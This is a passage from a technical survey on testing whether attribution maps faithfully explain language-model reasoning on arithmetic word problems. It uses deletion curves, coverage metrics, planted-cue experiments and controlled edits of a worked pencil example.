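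AttriCoT comes close to this on short problems. Its default scores are leave-one-out losses, and the first point on the AUPC curve is the same loss for the top-ranked unit. In the pencil solution, five units come before step 2 (four sentences, counting the question, and step 1), so the 20% limit allows only one deletion and no ranking could beat AttriCoT's. The GSM8K solutions in the experiment are longer, and the later points on their curves involve combinations that AttriCoT didn't measure. But the version of Thought Anchors in that experiment also deletes one unit at a time. The main difference is that AttriCoT, like the AUPC, uses only the tokens that the model wrote, and some of AttriCoT's lead probably comes from that match.

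DeltaTrace also matches its test closely. It explains the same response and uses the same end-of-text markers. The total it divides among the tokens is the difference between the two ends of the test's curve before rescaling. This gives it an advantage that AttnLRP and FlashTrace don't have. But a match doesn't guarantee a good result, since the perturbation method also masks parts of the input and had one of the worst scores on MATH. In Walker and Ewetz's tests on word problems with Qwen3-8B, the best RISE, 0.149, came from combining CAGE with ReAGent, which fills gaps with text from another model. Replacing sentences with the same markers as the test gave a slightly worse 0.154.

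A stricter comparison would compute the scores with one kind of change and test them with another. Suppose DeltaTrace, using end-of-text markers, ranks the boxes sentence first and the brother's age last. Changing the 3 in the boxes sentence to a 6 should then make the stored response much less probable, while changing the brother's age from 9 to 8 should make almost no difference. Both edits leave an ordinary math problem, so a damaged prompt couldn't explain the result.

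## Testing scores against sentences known to matter

Attribution scores can also be tested without deleting anything from the prompt, which would damage it. The tester decides beforehand which sentences the solution needs, adds some that it doesn't, and compares their scores. In the pencil problem, the sentences about the boxes and about giving pencils away should score high, and the brother's age should score low. The result is easy to interpret, but the list of needed sentences comes from the correct solution, which may not be how the model got its answer.

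### Coverage on word problems

Walker and Ewetz ran this kind of test to evaluate CAGE, their method for tracing scores back through the written working. They used the same set as in their deletion tests, 1,258 MultiArith and SVAMP problems with "Unrelated sentence." inserted among the original sentences. The model wrote its solution freely, and the target was its last sentence, which gives the answer.

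They count every original sentence as needed, and they expect a good map to divide its score about equally among them. If a problem has $n$ needed sentences, and sentence $j$ receives a share $r_j$ of the map's total score, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\!\left( \frac{1}{2n} \le r_j \le \frac{3}{2n} \right)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Coverage is therefore the fraction of needed sentences whose score lies between half and one and a half times an equal share.

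If the boxes sentence and the giving-away sentence are the two needed ones in the invented tracing example, an equal share is 0.5 and the accepted range runs from 0.25 to 0.75. The direct scores of 0.2 and 0.8 both fall outside this range, so their coverage is 0. The traced scores were 0.55 and 0.45, which are both within it, so their coverage is 1.

The table gives average coverage for Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, first with direct scores and then with traced scores. In this experiment, context length probing works like sentence replacement but measures the shift in all the predicted probabilities, not just those of the text the model wrote.

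| Scoring method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.551 → 0.635 | 0.160 → 0.151 | 0.382 → 0.414 | 0.582 → 0.580 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.518 → 0.621 | 0.148 → 0.153 | 0.353 → 0.378 | 0.406 → 0.399 |
| Context length probing | 0.411 → 0.483 | 0.441 → 0.502 | 0.368 → 0.456 | 0.423 → 0.446 |
| ReAGent | 0.252 → 0.437 | 0.309 → 0.472 | 0.196 → 0.458 | 0.250 → 0.436 |
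| Sentence replacement | 0.237 → 0.420 | 0.262 → 0.437 | 0.191 → 0.442 | 0.230 → 0.425 |

Tracing raised coverage in 17 of the 20 comparisons, and the three losses were all smaller than 0.01. The average gain was 40%, but it came mostly from ReAGent and sentence replacement, which gained 87% on average. The other three methods gained 9% on average.

Even the best result, 0.635, leaves more than a third of the needed sentences outside the accepted range. The results for integrated gradients also show that a finding on one model may not hold for another. Direct coverage fell from 0.551 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.160 on the 8-billion-parameter one. RISE, the area under the deletion curve, also worsened, from 0.257 to 0.429, so the coverage measure alone doesn't explain the drop. Walker and Ewetz used 20 integration steps, which may be too few for the larger model.

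### What a flat map would score

A more basic problem with these numbers is that a map can reach a coverage of 1 by giving every sentence the same score. In one of Walker and Ewetz's examples, an unrelated sentence separates each original sentence from the next. If a problem has three original sentences and two unrelated ones, a uniform map gives each sentence a share of 0.2. The accepted range for three needed sentences is 0.17 to 0.5, so this map has a coverage of 1, although it doesn't distinguish the needed sentences from the unrelated ones. The same is true for longer problems, as long as the unrelated sentences don't outnumber the needed ones.

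This happens because the formula has no term for the distractors. They lower the coverage only by taking score away from the needed sentences, and they can hold half of the total score before the coverage has to fall. Walker and Ewetz meant high coverage to show that a map concentrates on the important sentences, but it mostly shows that the map is even. A better measure would count how often every needed sentence outranks every distractor, since an even map would fail it.

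We should partly discount the gains from tracing, because it often takes a score that sat mainly on one sentence and spreads it over several, as in the pencil example, and spreading alone can raise coverage. But spreading alone can't improve RISE, which doesn't depend on the sizes of the scores, and tracing did better in every RISE comparison on these problems.

### Where coverage and deletion disagree

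The two tests agree much less about which scoring method to use in the first place. These are the results for direct scores on Qwen3 8B:

| Scoring method | Coverage (higher is better) | RISE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.582 | 0.204 |
| Context length probing | 0.423 | 0.161 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.406 | 0.223 |
| ReAGent | 0.250 | 0.202 |
| Sentence replacement | 0.230 | 0.195 |

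Integrated gradients rank first of the five methods on coverage but fourth on RISE, while sentence replacement ranks last on coverage and second on RISE. Some of the gaps in RISE are too small to mean much (0.204 and 0.202 are practically the same), but the gap between integrated gradients and context length probing is large enough to matter. Integrated gradients also rank first on coverage and fourth on RISE for Qwen3 4B, but on Llama 3 8B the two tests rank the methods in the same order, apart from a tie on RISE.

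Some disagreement is to be expected, because a map can rank sentences correctly but score them very unevenly. For example, three needed sentences might have scores of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. If removing them in that order does the most harm, no other map can have a better RISE, yet the coverage is 0. Even scores would be reasonable to require if needed sentences mattered equally to the model, but there is no general reason why they should. The boxes sentence, for instance, contains both factors of the product, while the question contains no numbers.

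RISE is a better guide to faithfulness than a coverage score, despite its problems with damaged prompts, because it runs the model and measures what changes. A coverage score compares an attribution map with a list of sentences that would be the same for every model.

### What the solution needs and what the model uses

Suppose a model recognizes the boxes sentence from its training text and answers "7" almost regardless of what follows. A faithful map might give the boxes sentence 0.9 and the giving-away sentence 0.1, for a coverage of 0. An unfaithful map that gave each sentence 0.5 would have a coverage of 1. If a model takes a shortcut, a faithful map should fail this test, so a low score could mean either that the map is unfaithful or that it is faithful and the model is not doing what we hoped. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this bias.

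The measure can also fail to detect that a model has used a distractor. If the model adds the brother's age and answers 16, a faithful map might give 0.4 to the sentence about the boxes, 0.3 to the giving-away sentence and 0.3 to the sentence about the brother. The coverage is still 1, because both needed sentences are within the range.

The list of needed sentences may itself be wrong. Walker and Ewetz treat every original sentence as needed, but some SVAMP problems contain irrelevant information added on purpose. Under their rule, the brother's age would count as a needed sentence in the pencil problem. With the question left out as before, there would be three needed sentences and a range of 0.17 to 0.5. The traced scores of 0.55, 0.45 and 0 and the direct scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0 would then both have a coverage of one third, so this one wrong label would remove tracing's whole advantage.

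Evidence from medicine suggests that distractors as easy to spot as "Unrelated sentence." also weaken the test. *EXCISE* (2026) describes a method that uses attribution to find a distracting sentence in a medical question and then blocks it. A version without attribution blocked the sentence that fitted worst with the others and reached comparable accuracy, because that sentence was usually the planted distractor. In the 4% to 9% of misled cases where some other sentence fitted worse, the full method recovered most of the correct answers and the simple version almost none. Only these harder cases show whether attribution adds anything. For arithmetic, a comparable distractor would have to belong in the story and contain a number the model might mistakenly use, such as "Maya's brother has 9 pencils."

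A better list would come from the model's behavior. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) does this for a different kind of explanation, in which the model states which pieces of outside information it relied on. The statement is wrong if it omits a piece that influenced the answer or includes one that didn't, regardless of whether the piece should have influenced it. The overall score weighs the two kinds of error so that naming everything, naming nothing and guessing all score 0.50, whereas a flat map can reach 1 on coverage. The same scheme would work for word problems if testers counted a sentence as needed only when changing its number changes the model's answer.

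### Following a variable through a long text

Another option is a task the model can hardly get right without the marked text. Variable tracking, from the RULER benchmark, comes close. As *Expansion Span* (2024) describes it, a long, noisy text defines a series of variables, many as copies of earlier ones, and the model has to find all the variables that share a given value. An invented example might scatter "A = 48213", "B = A" and "C = B" through pages of filler and ask which variables equal 48213. The value is arbitrary, so the model can't have memorized the answer. The sentences it needs are the assignments in the chain.

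Liang and colleagues used 400 such texts to test DeltaTrace and six other methods on Qwen3-8B. They measured recall, the percentage of the tokens in the needed assignments that a method placed among its top-ranked tokens. The cutoff was the top 10% of the text's tokens for chains of two or four steps, 20% for six steps and 30% for ten. Averaged over the four lengths, recall was 87.8% for DeltaTrace, 76.6% for FlashTrace and 30.0% for simple perturbation. A random ranking would average 17.5% with these cutoffs, so perturbation did only somewhat better than chance. This may be because the model's written working repeats the chain, so deleting one assignment from the text hardly changes the probability of the answer.

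These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. Pan and colleagues, who released the texts, had earlier measured recall on them with a cutoff of 10% throughout. For the two-step chains, both studies used the same model, texts and cutoff, yet AttnLRP's recall was 21% in the earlier study and 83% in the later one. FlashTrace's recall barely changed, from 70% to 72%. Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens in the body of the text, which may explain much of the difference if AttnLRP gives high scores to instructions or formatting.

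Recall and deletion rank the methods differently here as well. In the study by Liang and colleagues, AttnLRP had better recall than FlashTrace on the two-step chains but a much worse RISE. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, AttnLRP selected all the supporting facts more often than any other method but had the worst RISE of the seven. The test used only 48 questions, and AttnLRP beat DeltaTrace on recall by a single question, but its RISE was more than five times as high.

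Variable tracking is very different from solving a word problem. The model only copies values, whereas the hard part of a word problem is working out how to combine the numbers. The evidence labels are also less reliable than they seem, because three of the four sets contain only one chain, and the model could answer those by listing every variable in the text without following any assignments.

### Models trained to follow a known rule

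Researchers can also train a model on a task that has only one workable solution. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained very small networks to tell well-formed strings of symbols from corrupted ones until the networks made no mistakes. In the simplest artificial language they used, a string is well-formed if its first two symbols match, so "aabcb" is allowed and "cabcb" is not. A faithful method should find that these two symbols matter together and that the rest don't.

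The methods in this study score pairs of symbols, so they are more relevant to multiplication than methods that score single symbols, because the 3 and the 4 in the pencil problem also matter jointly. A result of 1 means that the method always ranked the right pair first, and chance is about 0.5. The simplest method removes both symbols and records the change in the output. Its score ranged from about chance to perfect depending on what replaced the symbols' embeddings: 0.49 with zeros, 0.53 with replacements from corrupted strings, and 1.00 with replacements from well-formed strings.

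A second language consisted of nested round and square brackets. The same method scored 0.68 with zeros, but 1.00 when each round bracket became a square one and vice versa. That replacement keeps the structure of the string and changes its content, much as replacing "3 boxes" with "6 boxes" does. This result doesn't settle how to choose comparison inputs for word problems. When Jumelet and Zuidema tested RoBERTa, a much larger model that judged whether English sentences were grammatical, zeros gave some of the best results. They couldn't tell whether their earlier findings had failed to carry over or whether RoBERTa relied less on grammar than they assumed. They call this the attribution generalisation problem, and it applies equally to carrying results from bracket strings to arithmetic.

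Perfect accuracy doesn't fully establish which rule a model follows. Jumelet and Zuidema corrupted each bracket string by changing one bracket, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type. A network could therefore reach 100% accuracy by counting the brackets of each type, without checking how they nest. Some attribution methods got perfect scores, which suggests that Jumelet and Zuidema's network did check nesting.

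In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) also control the inside of the model. They provide 86 small transformers, each trained to run a known algorithm on a known circuit, meaning a particular set of internal components and connections. For most of them, a tool first converts a short program into a transformer, and Gupta and colleagues then train a new transformer to match it under interventions. They run both models on one input, replace the value of one component with its value from another input, and penalize the new model if the two outputs differ. They also swap the values of components outside the circuit and penalize the new model if its output changes. Without this last step, components outside the circuit often affected the output.

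Gupta and colleagues tested how well five circuit-finding methods recovered the correct circuit in 16 of these models, where it is known. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect, did significantly better than every other method except one that scores connections with integrated gradients. A simpler gradient method did poorly.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such small models won't give faithful results on large ones. That probably holds for many failures but not all. The small models had unusually small gradients, possibly because of their training, and a gradient method might fail for that reason alone.

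Tests on these models also resemble word problems less than variable tracking does. Each model runs a single algorithm on short sequences of symbols, and the methods compared score internal connections instead of words.

### EPT-X

Kim, Ki and colleagues (2022) came closer to the real task with *EPT-X*, an early solver for algebra problems. It first writes a short description of each number and unknown, then produces equations from the problem and these descriptions. If Tom has 12 coins worth $2.20, for example, the description of the 12 might be "the total number of coins". These explanations are text, not attribution scores, but Kim and colleagues judged them for plausibility and faithfulness, which they believed no earlier work on algebra word problems had done.

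The plausibility results differed between automatic and human evaluation. On an automatic measure of word overlap with human descriptions, the system scored 60.1 on the development problems, slightly above the 57.2 for descriptions written by people. Human readers found the same system's explanations plausible for only 167 of 365 problems (45.8%).

To test faithfulness, Kim and colleagues withheld parts of the input and counted the edits needed to turn the old equations into the new ones. Without the descriptions, the equations changed by 6.6 edits on average, which they took as evidence that the system used the descriptions. With only the descriptions, the equations changed by 1.2 edits, so the system failed the test for sufficient explanations, which required fewer than one. In a separate check, people wrote equations from the descriptions alone and matched the system's equations on 55.1%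 of problems. Kim and colleagues count those explanations as faithful, but the check measures what a person can work out from a description, and the system may have processed it differently.

The most useful part of the study is a pair of variants whose faithfulness is known from their design. One produces equations from the descriptions alone, so its equations must depend on them. The other also writes descriptions but produces equations from the problem alone, so its descriptions can't have influenced the equations, however sensible they look. Making the explanations faithful lowered accuracy. The variant that used only its descriptions solved 62.2% of the test problems, compared with 69.6% for the original system and 73.7% for the variant that didn't use them.

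These figures also cast doubt on the 6.6 edits. The variant that ignored the descriptions did best, so they evidently weren't necessary for solving the problems. The original system had always received descriptions in training, so some of the change may have come from an unfamiliar input, as in a deletion test.

Kim and colleagues also examined 118 problems the system got wrong. In 32 of them, it had described an irrelevant number, such as a year, instead of one the solution needed. A test based on the correct solution would give these explanations lower scores even when they reveal the cause of the error.

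## Checking whether the model relies on surface cues

A *surface cue* is a word or pattern that often goes with an answer in the data without determining it, as "left" often goes with subtraction. Suppose a model subtracts whenever a problem contains "left", but an attribution map of the pencil problem shades only the 3, the 4 and the 5. A reader of the map would miss the cue and may trust the model on problems where "left" doesn't mean subtraction. A map can also shade "gives away" when the model would have answered "7" with any other verb in its place. The reader then wrongly concludes that the model's answer depended on understanding that phrase.

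*Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) gives an example of the second mistake. A question-answering model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries, and integrated gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in both descriptions. But when Ye et al. changed one or both words to "romance", the model still answered "yes". Their own method, which scores pairs of words, had given "documentary" little weight.

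Most readers who see "documentary" shaded will expect the answer to change when it is replaced with "romance", so that is the edit to test. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that integrated gradients was wrong, though. The method usually compares the input with mask or padding tokens, so the high scores may have meant only that the model needed some word in that position, not that word in particular. The replacement may also have lowered the probability of "yes" without changing the answer.

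### Solvers that didn't need the question

The best-known evidence that models rely on surface cues in word problems comes from small networks trained to turn a problem into an equation. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, tested three such solvers on two collections of simple problems, MAWPS and ASDiv-A. They trained the solvers on complete problems, then removed the question from every test problem, leaving only the story. They also built a solver that couldn't use word order, so it couldn't tell "Jack gave Mary 3 pens" from "Mary gave Jack 3 pens". The table shows the percentage of correct answers, including on SVAMP, the collection they created in response.

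| Solver and input | MAWPS | ASDiv-A | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best solver, full problem | 88.7 | 82.2 | 43.8 |
| Best solver, question removed | 77.7 | 64.4 | 30.8 |
| Solver without word order, full problem | 77.9 | 51.2 | 18.3 |
| Always the most common type of equation | 17.7 | 21.2 | 11.7 |

The best solver's 77.7% accuracy on MAWPS problems without their questions doesn't come entirely from shortcuts. If Jack has 8 pens and gives 3 to Mary, a person could also guess that the question is how many pens Jack has now. The solver also made some use of questions, since it solved the full version of 71% of the problems it failed without them. The result for the solver without word order is harder to explain without shortcuts, because that solver matched the 77.7% without being able to follow who did what.

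Patel and colleagues examined this restricted solver's attention weights to see how it solved problems. Attention weights are more trustworthy here than in a transformer, because each position holds information about only one word. The solver usually attended to a single word. In a problem where John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses, it put all its weight on "every" and correctly multiplied 3 by 8. Patel and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that John delivers 24 letters in all and the solver had to find the number of houses. It still put all its weight on "every" and answered 3 × 24 = 72. The attention weights revealed the cue in this case, but the edited problem was needed to show that the cue was misleading. Patel and colleagues don't claim that the other solvers worked this way.

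SVAMP contains 1,000 variations of 100 simple math problems, made by changing the question, changing or reordering the information, or adding an irrelevant sentence. The best solver correctly answered 78.3% of the problems with two numbers, but only 25.4% of those with three. A solver that has learned to combine whatever numbers it finds would show this pattern, since problems with two numbers require both.

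Newcomb and Kalita (2022), in *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, deleted words from the problems given to the simplest of these solvers. Removing every noun and verb lowered its accuracy on MAWPS from 85.7% to 55.3%, and leaving only the numbers lowered it to 12.2%. They also removed words one at a time, always choosing the word whose removal reduced the solver's confidence least, until the answer became wrong. For half of the problems the solver could originally solve, this took the removal of more than about 68% of the words.

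One of these problems said that Emily collects some cards, her father gives her more, and Bruce has some apples, and asked how many cards Emily has. The solver still produced the right equation when the text contained only the three numbers and the words "Bruce" and "apples", without even "more", the obvious keyword for addition. It first went wrong when "Bruce" was removed, perhaps because the name had marked the apples as someone else's.

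Newcomb and Kalita conclude that the solver wasn't following the meaning of the problems. They are probably right, but the deletions make the evidence look stronger than it is. The procedure searches for words the solver can do without, so it tends to find the nonsensical text that the solver handles best. A solver that defaults to addition will also get an addition problem right from almost any text. Even if the solver can do without "more", it may still have used the word in the full problem, where several words pointed to addition. Newcomb and Kalita also note that the solver was highly confident on almost every input, even when wrong, which makes the order of deletions less reliable.

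### Separating numbers, operations and wording

Edits that keep the problem meaningful avoid most of these difficulties. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares edits that change the correct answer with edits that don't. In the pencil problem, changing 3 boxes of 4 pencils to 2 boxes of 6 leaves the answer at 7, because both make 12 pencils. Changing it to 6 boxes of 4 raises the answer to 19. A model that calculates should change its answer only in the second case.

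Their simplest measure is how often the answer changes,

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(r \neq r')\right]$$

where $r$ is the model's answer before the edit, $r'$ is its answer afterwards, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if they differ. When the edits preserve the correct answer, this gives the unwanted *direct effect* of the numbers. When the edits alter the correct answer, it gives the *total effect*, which should be high. For wording, they replaced the story with another that needed the same operations, or with one that needed different operations. They couldn't change an operation without also changing some words, so they inferred its influence by comparing these two effects.

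In one study, thirteen GPT models had to answer original and altered versions of problems with numbers up to 300, without written working. Most changed their answers almost as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. The exceptions were the largest GPT-3 models, which had 175 billion parameters and were trained to follow instructions. On two-number problems, the best of them, Davinci-003, changed its answer in only 17% of cases where the correct answer stayed the same. On three-number problems, it did so in 87%.

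The 87% isn't necessarily evidence that the model relies on surface cues, because a model that can't do the arithmetic in one pass will also give different wrong answers to 3 × 4 − 5 and 2 × 6 − 5. To show that the model relies on a cue, we need errors that follow it, such as subtracting whenever the word "left" appears.

Some models did better on a second measure, based on the probabilities of the correct answers. Edits that changed the correct answer had about 30 times the effect of edits that preserved it in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and about 1,000 times the effect in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion. Yet the answers these models gave were nearly as unstable as before. Attribution scores also explain probabilities or logits, so an attribution map could show a model responding to the right numbers even though it rarely gives the right answer.

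### GSM-Symbolic and the irrelevant clause

Later tests used GSM8K problems and let models write out their working. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each one 50 times. They tested 25 models, mostly open ones with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. Most models also did better on the original problems than on the variants, possibly because the originals were in their training data.

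Accuracy also varied between the 50 versions of the test, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B. Much of this variation could be chance, although Mirzadeh and colleagues treat it as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of 4 points, and a 12-point gap between the best and worst of 50 scores would not be unusual.

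Their most striking result came from adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the pencil problem, the clause might be "2 of the pencils are shorter than the rest", which could lead a model to subtract 2 and answer 5. Such clauses reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Models still did poorly when the prompt contained solved versions of the same question or examples with similar irrelevant information. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models imitate solutions from training problems, which seldom include unnecessary information.

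Later work has weakened the claims about changed names and numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran this part of the study on 20 of the open models. The 50 variants of one problem tend to be easy or hard together, so 5,000 answers contain much less information than 5,000 answers to unrelated problems. When they accounted for this, only 8 models showed a statistically significant change. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. They measured size by adding the base-10 logarithms of a problem's numbers, so changing 3 boxes to 30 adds 1. Controlling for this sum removed the significance in half of the remaining cases.

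A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original problems to compare against. Długosz and colleagues also didn't retest the irrelevant clauses, where the reported drops were much larger. Their results are most useful for designing edits, because changing 3 boxes to 6 tests whether the model uses the number of boxes, while changing 3 to 3,427 also tests whether it can multiply large numbers.

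Długosz and colleagues also tested the 8 affected models with four new prompts, two of which asked for a Python program instead of a worked solution. For 5 of the models, the change in accuracy was no longer significant with any of the four. However, *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of solving GSM-Symbolic problems and found that the method that relied on code was the least robust to changes in a problem. If a model misreads the problem, its code can run correctly and still give the wrong answer.

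### How newer models do

Some earlier models were less accurate on GSM-Plus, a 2024 collection of GSM8K problems edited in eight ways. According to *Adaptive Multi-Expert Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Routing and Uncertainty-Guided Aggregation* (2026), GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.3% on GSM8K to 85.6% on GSM-Plus. The accuracy of MetaMath-7B, an open model with extra training in mathematics, fell from 66.7% to 44.4%.

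*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic and applies seven families of edits at increasing strength. The stronger models largely handled changes in format and wording, but models still failed on questions with impossible premises. In the pencil problem, an impossible premise would be Maya giving away 15 pencils when she has only 12. A model that gives a number anyway may be applying a familiar procedure without checking that the story makes sense.

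Distractors still lower the accuracy of some models. *QMFOL* (2026) tested models on formal logic problems with up to 20 irrelevant rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were among the models whose accuracy fell least, while Qwen3-32B, an open model, lost 26 percentage points. Much of the attribution research on mathematics uses smaller models from the Qwen3 family. We can't infer from the logic result how those models handle word problems, but it is a reason not to assume that they are as robust as the leading commercial models.

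A drop in accuracy after adding a clause could come from the clause's meaning, the extra number or the added length. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates these causes by pairing each misleading clause with a harmless one that contains the same number. Adding harmless text to problems changed accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, so length alone seems to have little effect. In the pencil problem, the brother's age is a harmless clause, so the sentence about shorter pencils is a better test of whether a model can ignore a number that appears relevant.

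### Would attribution have revealed the cue?

Except for the analysis of "every", the tests on word problems found weaknesses by editing the problems, without using attribution scores. But scores can sometimes point to a cue that nobody suspected. Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients on a model that answered questions about images, and found that words such as "what", "many" and "color" often got the highest scores. When they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy. This result is less striking because the model kept 44% with no question at all.

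Their attacks are better evidence. They used high-scoring words to write three phrases that add no content, such as "in not a lot of words", and put them in front of the questions. Counting a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly with each phrase, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 19%. Three phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "answer this", reduced it only to 46.9%. This shows that the high-scoring words did influence the model. But the experiment can't show how many cues the scores missed, because nobody knew the full list.

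Planting a cue solves that problem. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial tokens to film reviews and online comments so that the tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another meant "negative". In a second, the token counted only if a particular companion token was also present. In a third, the label depended on the order of two tokens. They trained classifiers on a mixture of ordinary and altered texts.

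Before testing any maps, they checked that the classifiers had learned the cue. On new texts where the cue determined the label, the classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained only on ordinary texts performed at chance. A faithful map should therefore rank the planted tokens first. For BERT on short film reviews, the table shows the fraction of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting only the top token for the single-token cue and the top two for the others.

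| Method | Single token | Token with companion | Order of two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the list | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average of the list | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, compared with zeros | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, compared with mask tokens | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered inputs | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

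The first two rows use the same gradients, but positive and negative values cancelled in the average, which was enough to make the method miss most of the planted tokens. Integrated gradients, which has the stronger theory behind it, missed the single token in 71% of reviews when the baseline was a list of zeros. The cue determined the label almost perfectly, so the maps failed to show a shortcut that the model plainly relied on.

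The length of the gradient is not reliable for every model and cue. On an LSTM, an older kind of network, it found only about half of the planted tokens when the cue involved two of them, while gradient × input found the planted token every time when the cue was a single token. Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient's length for BERT and simple combinations of tokens, and warn that a method that succeeds on a one-token cue may not succeed on a slightly harder one.

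Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in images. For example, they added a hospital tag to X-rays from one age group and trained a model that came to rely on the tag. They compared the model's attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. To check for false alarms, they also made maps of the same tagged images for a normal model, after confirming that the tag hardly ever changed its prediction.

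On X-rays, the plain gradient maps had a similarity to the ideal map of 0.65 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the one that didn't. On dog photographs, the figures were 0.71 and 0.76, so the maps were slightly closer to the ideal for the model that didn't rely on the tag. A conspicuous object may get a high score even when the model doesn't use it. If this also happens with text, a map of a word problem could highlight numbers and words like "left" even when the model doesn't use them.

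Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a model for use. None of the three kinds of explanation led people to clearly reject the faulty models when they didn't know what cue to look for. Even when they did know, attribution maps didn't help enough, and only a method that tests for a named concept did, with a median rating of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues.

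None of these studies planted a cue in arithmetic word problems, and neither did the attribution studies on MATH, GSM8K, MultiArith or SVAMP described earlier, so it is unknown how often an attribution map would reveal that a language model subtracts because of the word "left". Reliance on a cue is probably harder to detect in arithmetic than in film reviews, because a planted token in a review determines the label by itself, while "left" determines only the operation and the answer still depends on the numbers.

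A planted-cue test for arithmetic would be fairly easy to build. Someone could train a model on problems in which the word "blue" always means subtraction, whatever the story says, then test it on problems like one where Maya has 12 pencils and receives 5 blue ones. If the model subtracts on nearly all of them and a model without this training adds, the trained model is relying on the cue. A faithful attribution map of the difference between the logits of "7" (12 − 5) and "17" (12 + 5) should then rank "blue" above "receives".

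### Editing the pencil problem

Until such a test exists, the best available check is to edit the problem and see whether the model behaves as its map implies. Suppose the target is again the logit of "7" minus the logit of "17", so that parts of the problem that make the model subtract the 5 get high scores. We can compare a calculating model with the earlier keyword-matching model, which subtracts the 5 if "left" appears and, we now assume, adds it otherwise. Both models ignore the brother's age.

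| Edit | Calculating model | Keyword-matching model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| "gives away" becomes "is given" | 17 | 7 |
| 5 pencils "left over from last year", and the question asks how many she has | 17 | 7 |
| 3 boxes become 6 | 19 | 19 |
| The brother is 8 | 7 | 7 |
| No question | no set answer, though 7 is a fair guess | 17 |

Another test replaces "gives away" with "is given". For the calculating model, "gives away" should have a high score on the original problem, and "is given" should have a negative score on the edited one because it favors 17. For the keyword-matching model, both phrases should score close to zero and "left" should keep its high score. This edit won't expose a model whose keyword is "gives away", since that model would also switch to 17. An extra version can expose that model: "A shop gives away pencils, and she takes 5. How many pencils does she have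 now?" The answer is 17, but a model that subtracts on seeing "gives away" would answer 7.

The version with pencils left over from last year keeps the word "left" but reverses its meaning. The score for "left" should stay high for the keyword-matching model and drop to around zero or below for the calculating model. If the model answers 7 here and the map of the original problem gave "left" a low score, that map probably failed to show a cue the model uses.

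**Changing the numbers** can catch recall but doesn't separate calculation from keyword matching. Both models use the number of boxes, so it should get a high attribution score in both when the comparison input has a different number and the target is the original answer. *GSM-SEM* (2026) instead rewrites the story but keeps the final answer. This avoids working out new answers, but a model that had memorized the answer could pass if the numbers stayed the same.

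The change to 2 boxes of 6 pencils is harder for a map to predict. Changing only the 3 to a 2 makes the answer 3, and changing only the 4 to a 6 makes it 13, so each change alone should greatly reduce the logit of "7". Making both changes keeps the answer at 7, so the logit should stay roughly the same. A map that adds up separate scores can't predict this, even if each score correctly predicts the effect of its own edit.

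One test is to change the brother's age, which should have a score near zero for both models. If changing it from 9 to 8 changes the answer from 16 to 15, the model is adding the age, and a faithful map must give the age a high score. A stricter test compares two versions of the problem that use the same number, one with "Her brother is 2 years old" and the other with "2 of the pencils are shorter than the rest". The correct answer is 7 in both versions. If the model answers 5 only in the second, it is responding to what the sentence seems to say about the pencils, and the 2 should have a high score only in that version.

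If we remove the question, the keyword-matching model loses "left" and switches to addition, which agrees with a high score for that word in the original map. The calculating model no longer has a defined task, so an answer of 7 is weak evidence of a shortcut. Replacing the question is a more informative test. If we ask "How many pencils did she have at first?", the calculating model should answer 12. A model that ignores questions would still answer 7, and its question words should score near zero when the target compares "7" with "12".

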